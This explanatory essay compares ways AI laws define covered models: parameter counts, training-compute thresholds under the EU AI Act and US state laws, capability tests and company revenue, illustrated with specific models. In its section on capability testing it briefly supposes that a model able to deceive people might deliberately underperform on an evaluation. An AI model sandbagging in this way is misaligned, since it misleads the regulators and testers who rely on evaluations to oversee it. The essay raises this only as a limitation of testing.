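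The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission can designate a model as having such risk. Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists seven criteria the Commission must take into account. The number of parameters comes first, followed by the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results (including autonomy and access to tools), reach among businesses, and the number of registered users. The annex sets no minimum number of parameters and doesn't rank the criteria.

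According to Taylor Wessing's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, a developer's technical documentation must state the model's architecture and number of parameters. The EU's AI Office can ask for that documentation, so it can learn a closed model's size even when that size isn't public.

### Rules that count compute or money

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold hasn't changed since the Act came into force in 2024. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, gives the same number and includes the Commission's power to change it.

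For the lower category, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replaced Recital 98's threshold of a billion parameters with a threshold for training compute. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission preferred compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so one threshold can cover both.

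The Commission derived the 10²³ FLOP threshold from eight models with roughly a billion parameters, and size and compute are only loosely related in its own examples. One model has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, because its developer used 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer used 36 trillion. Recital 98 would count the larger model as general-purpose but not the smaller one, while the guidelines do the reverse.

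A model above the threshold may fall outside the category if it can do only one thing, such as transcribe speech, and a model below it may fall inside if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

Three American states set a higher threshold. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines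 a "model weight" as a numerical parameter but doesn't limit how many a model may have.

According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute to train, as well as models distilled from them. In March 2026 the state dropped the $100 million threshold and the distillation clause and adopted California's $500 million revenue test. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which also requires yearly audits by an independent third party, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

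| Rule | What it counts | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, definition | tens of billions of parameters, plus dangerous abilities | revoked in January 2025 |
| EU Recital 98 | 1 billion parameters, plus a large amount of data | part of the Act, but creates no duties |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, plus kind of output | in use, not binding |
| EU Article 51, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | in force |
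| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the fullest duties | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue | takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits a year later |

Congress may replace the state rules. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the federal FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill with duties that depend on the developer's size. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, the act would override the parts of all three state laws that cover transparency, audits and incident reports.

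### Five models against the lines

No current rule sets a threshold at 100 billion parameters, but a legislator might choose it because it is a round number. The table applies this threshold and the EU's threshold for systemic risk to five models. The compute figures are 6ND estimates, using active parameters for the two DeepSeek models. The estimate for VibeThinker-3B covers its base model, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens and then on about 5.5 trillion more, mostly code.

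| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 100 billion parameters? | Over 10²⁵ FLOP? | A test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | yes | no | 44% on MMLU |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | no | no | 66% on MMLU |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | total yes, active no | no | 87% on MMLU |
| VibeThinker-3B (2026) | 3 billion | 4.2 × 10²³ | no | no | 94% on AIME26 |
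| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | total yes, active no | just under | 74% on MMLU-Pro |

If the law counts active parameters, only GPT-3 exceeds the threshold, and it is the oldest and by far the weakest of the models. If the law counts total parameters, the threshold also covers the two DeepSeek models, as a legislator would presumably want. But it still covers GPT-3 and excludes Llama 3 8B, which scores 22 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a twentieth of the parameters. It also excludes VibeThinker-3B, which matches the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 on the AIME contest, though not on science questions.

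All five models exceed the EU's threshold of 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Ranking them by compute correctly places Llama 3 8B above GPT-3, and V4-Pro comes first. But the ranking places VibeThinker-3B below Llama 3 8B, although VibeThinker solves contest problems that Llama has no realistic chance of solving.

V4-Pro probably crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, though outsiders cannot be certain. The estimate falls short by 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3's whole training run, but it leaves out the computation used for post-training, for any synthetic text that DeepSeek generated for its own use, and for attention over long texts. The Commission explicitly counts the first two, and its general rule would include the third.

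The ambiguity about parameters can also distort a compute estimate. Someone who put total instead of active parameters into the formula would wrongly place DeepSeek-V3 over the EU's upper threshold and V4-Pro over the American one as well. But compute has a correct value, because the chips performed a definite number of operations, whereas whether a model has 49 billion or 1.6 trillion parameters depends on how the law defines the term.

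With the correct count, none of the five models comes near 10²⁶, so the three state laws don't cover even V4-Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

### Why a parameter line works badly

Legislators could specify whether a threshold applies to total or active parameters. They would also need to specify whether the count includes vocabulary tables, image encoders and auxiliary modules. A company could also offer a service in which two 60-billion-parameter models check each other's answers, and neither model would exceed a threshold of 100 billion.

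A developer could also avoid the rules by keeping a model just under the parameter threshold, with almost no sacrifice in performance. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, reducing a model from 110 to 99 billion parameters raises its predicted loss by less than 0.003 if the training text stays the same. Using the saved compute to train on more text would make up most or all of the difference.

A fixed parameter threshold also becomes outdated as small models improve. One set a few years ago just above 13 billion parameters would now miss the best models of about that size. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models of that size have gone from solving almost none of the hardest MATH problems to solving nearly all of them. Lowering the threshold would cover the new models but also many old, weak ones, because no parameter threshold can separate models of the same size. A threshold of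 3 billion would cover VibeThinker-3B, but also BTLM-3B-8K from 2023, which is far less capable.

Distillation makes this worse because it can transfer some of a large model's abilities to a small one that the rule doesn't cover. Extra reasoning at run time and tools such as search can also improve a small model's results without adding parameters. Parameter counts don't measure autonomy or tool use, which the European Commission accepts can be decisive when it designates a model.

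Most leading commercial developers keep the sizes of their models secret, and outsiders can't estimate them well. This makes it hard for journalists and researchers to check whether a company is complying. It is less of a problem for a regulator that can demand the figure, as the AI Office can.

### What a parameter count is good for

One advantage of parameter count over almost any other measure is that the developer chooses it before training starts. Compute is less certain at that point because a company can decide to keep training, as Liquid AI did with its 350-million-parameter model. The Commission therefore asks developers who expect to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP to monitor their compute throughout the model's life.

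Once a model's parameters are public, anyone can count them with a short program that reads the dimensions of each matrix from the file. A developer could pad the file with useless parameters or remove some, but couldn't credibly misstate how many it contains. Training compute can't be calculated from the file. Anyone can verify that VibeThinker-3B has about 3 billion parameters, for example, but nobody outside Alibaba can tell from the file whether its base model was trained on 23 trillion tokens or 10 trillion.

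Size also determines what hardware someone needs to run or copy a model. At 4 bits per parameter, V4-Pro takes up at least 800 gigabytes. Running it requires about six of Nvidia's H200 data-centre processors, and copying it over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 18 hours. A 3-billion-parameter model takes up 1.5 gigabytes, runs on a laptop and can be copied over the same connection in two minutes.

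Parameter count is useful to a government that worries about theft or about who can run a model after its release, but for these risks small size is the warning sign. If two models have the same dangerous ability, the smaller one is easier to steal, hide and run without anyone noticing. A rule that exempted small models would exempt the ones that spread most easily.

### Whether compute escapes the same objections

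Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made one of the most detailed cases for using training compute in regulation in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute correlates with a model's abilities, and that developers can estimate it before training and others can verify it. They recommended using it as a first filter to trigger further scrutiny, not as the basis for deciding what precautions a model needs. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail.

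Training compute is a better regulatory target than parameter count in several ways. It is a more sensible measure of mixture-of-experts models, and it reflects the long training that some small models receive. It is also undermined less when developers spend the same training budget on a smaller model that makes many attempts at each problem, because this lowers the parameter count but not the training compute.

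Counting compute is still partly a matter of convention. The Commission counts all the operations a developer used to generate synthetic text for its own training, including text it discarded, but not those used to generate publicly accessible synthetic text. It also excludes tests, failed experiments and the training of reward models. It accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer who reported 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith would have met that standard even if the true figure were 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold of 10²⁵.

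Distillation remains a gap, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 writes a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each for a student model's private training set. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, generating them takes 7.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which counts towards the student's total. The 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train V3 doesn't count, although it is over 4,000 times as much and the student benefits from it.

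New York's original law tried to close this gap by covering distilled models. The National Law Review describes the clause as applying to a smaller model with similar capabilities, trained with a larger model or its output. The clause would have been hard to enforce. A regulator would have had to decide how similar the capabilities must be and find out where the training text came from, when chatbot output is now all over the web.

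A threshold based on training compute can also miss post-training that greatly improves a model. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Sina Weibo spent $7,800 on post-training VibeThinker-1.5B, which raised the model's AIME 2024 score about twelvefold. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, and with the speed and utilisation that the European Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100, $7,800 buys about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. One of the Commission's example models, also with 1.5 billion parameters, took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The threshold for modifying that model would be 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, about eight times the estimate for VibeThinker's post-training.

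California's law has a similar gap. SB 53 counts fine-tuning compute toward a model's total, but it defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, the full 10²⁶ operations. A company that uses little compute to make another company's frontier model much better at one dangerous task doesn't seem to qualify.

Training compute also excludes compute used after release. V4-Pro needs about 9.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so generating 100 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training it did. None of that counts towards any of the legal thresholds, even if it produces far better answers. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift from training to run-time compute could undermine such rules. The problem is real, though extra attempts help only where the model has some chance of success.

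Compute thresholds become outdated in two ways. Better methods make models below the threshold more capable, and cheaper hardware lets more models exceed it, including ones no longer near the frontier. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening small companies behind the frontier, so they will probably have to raise their threshold or rely more on the revenue test. The state's law requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

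A compute threshold therefore avoids the worst problem with a parameter threshold, which can rank GPT-3 above far better models. But distillation, cheap post-training and reasoning at run time still weaken a compute threshold, and it still becomes outdated. Outsiders also find training compute harder to check than the size of an open model.

### Testing what models can do

Regulators can instead test models for the abilities that cause concern. Executive Order 14110 included dangerous abilities in its definition of the models it covered, and the current American order leaves the decision to a security agency that can assess models itself. The EU's legal standard is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Crossing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets this standard.

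However, developers can't test a model until it exists, and by then they have spent the money and have a strong incentive to release it. Forecasts based on smaller models can help, and the Commission accepts them as evidence, but scores on a particular task are much harder to predict than loss.

A test can also miss an ability that the model has or could easily acquire. Testing VibeThinker-1.5B's base model would have given little indication of how well it could do mathematics after cheap post-training. For open-weight models, testers need to know what a determined user could make of them, which is why the 2023 order included models that someone could "easily" modify. Testers would have to try such modifications themselves, and they can never be sure they have tried the best ones.

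Contamination and training on the test task raise scores. Developers can lower scores when they know that a high one brings new duties. They might leave a subject out of post-training and add it later, or train the model to refuse the test questions. A model that can deceive people might do badly on the test on purpose.

Another problem with the EU's standard is that it compares a model with the best ones of its time. The Commission sets no fixed level for "high-impact capabilities" and expects the required level to rise. A model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when better models appear, so a fixed level of ability would suit that kind of risk better, if regulators could agree on how to measure it.

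### Rules aimed at companies

Lawmakers can also base a rule on the developer's revenue instead of on the model. Revenue is easy to define, companies know it before they start training, and public companies already publish audited accounts. It also roughly indicates who can afford lawyers and safety staff. California counts affiliates' revenue too, so a large company can't avoid the rule by training its models in a small subsidiary.

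But revenue is an even worse guide to a model's abilities than size. A start-up can raise several billion dollars and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. In California it would have to publish basic information and report incidents, but not follow a risk plan. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new laws may then be necessary.

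A threshold based on compute spending, which New York first used, would cover such a start-up, but it would also become outdated as computing prices fell. With an H100 running at half its peak speed for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $112 million, close to the law's $100 million threshold. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost $56 million and fall outside the definition, although the model would be no less capable.

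Federal legislators are also relying on revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft Great American AI Act largely follows the state laws' definitions, but adds a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers, whereas the state laws have one only for large developers. That would exempt the start-up even from the basic duties. All these rules still use a compute threshold, so revenue mainly determines which companies above it have additional duties.

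### A filter is not a measure of danger

Under California's law, officials revising the definitions should look for a simple test that lets developers tell early whether they are covered and lets outsiders verify the answer. The table compares the four kinds of rule on timing and verification and gives a typical case that each one misses.

| Rule based on | When the developer knows | Whether outsiders can check | A typical miss |
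|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | before training | easily for open models, not for closed ones | a small model with excellent training |
| Training compute | roughly before training | only with access to records | a cheap but effective modification |
| Capability tests | after training | yes, with access and expertise | an ability the testers failed to bring out |
| Company revenue | before training | yes, where accounts are public | a capable model from a new company |

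These standards measure how convenient a rule is, not whether it finds dangerous models. Parameter counts meet them fairly well, and capability tests meet them poorly. Convenience matters most when a rule is used as a filter to decide which models someone should examine more closely.

A compute threshold can be a good filter for choosing which models to test, even if it is a bad measure of danger. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of which have a dangerous ability, and 50 models are above the threshold, including 9 of the 10. Examiners then have to test only 50 models instead of 1,000, and the developers of the 41 harmless ones lose some time and money. If the government banned every model above the threshold, it would ban those 41 harmless models and still allow a dangerous one.

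Article 51 mostly works as a filter. A developer whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can then argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The developer must provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. For models below the threshold, the Commission can use the seven criteria of Annex XIII, one of which is the number of parameters. Treating parameter count as one criterion among several is sensible, because a large total count combined with high scores and many users is stronger evidence than any of these alone.

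The American state laws have no comparable way to cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's officials can recommend new definitions once a year, but only the legislature can adopt them. If a small distilled model turned out to be dangerous, the state would need a new law before it could apply these duties to the developer.

A filter also gets worse without the examiners noticing. If small models improve until 5 of the 10 dangerous ones lie below the line, the examiners will still test about 50 models a year, and their work will look much the same. They can find out what they are missing only by also testing some models below the line.
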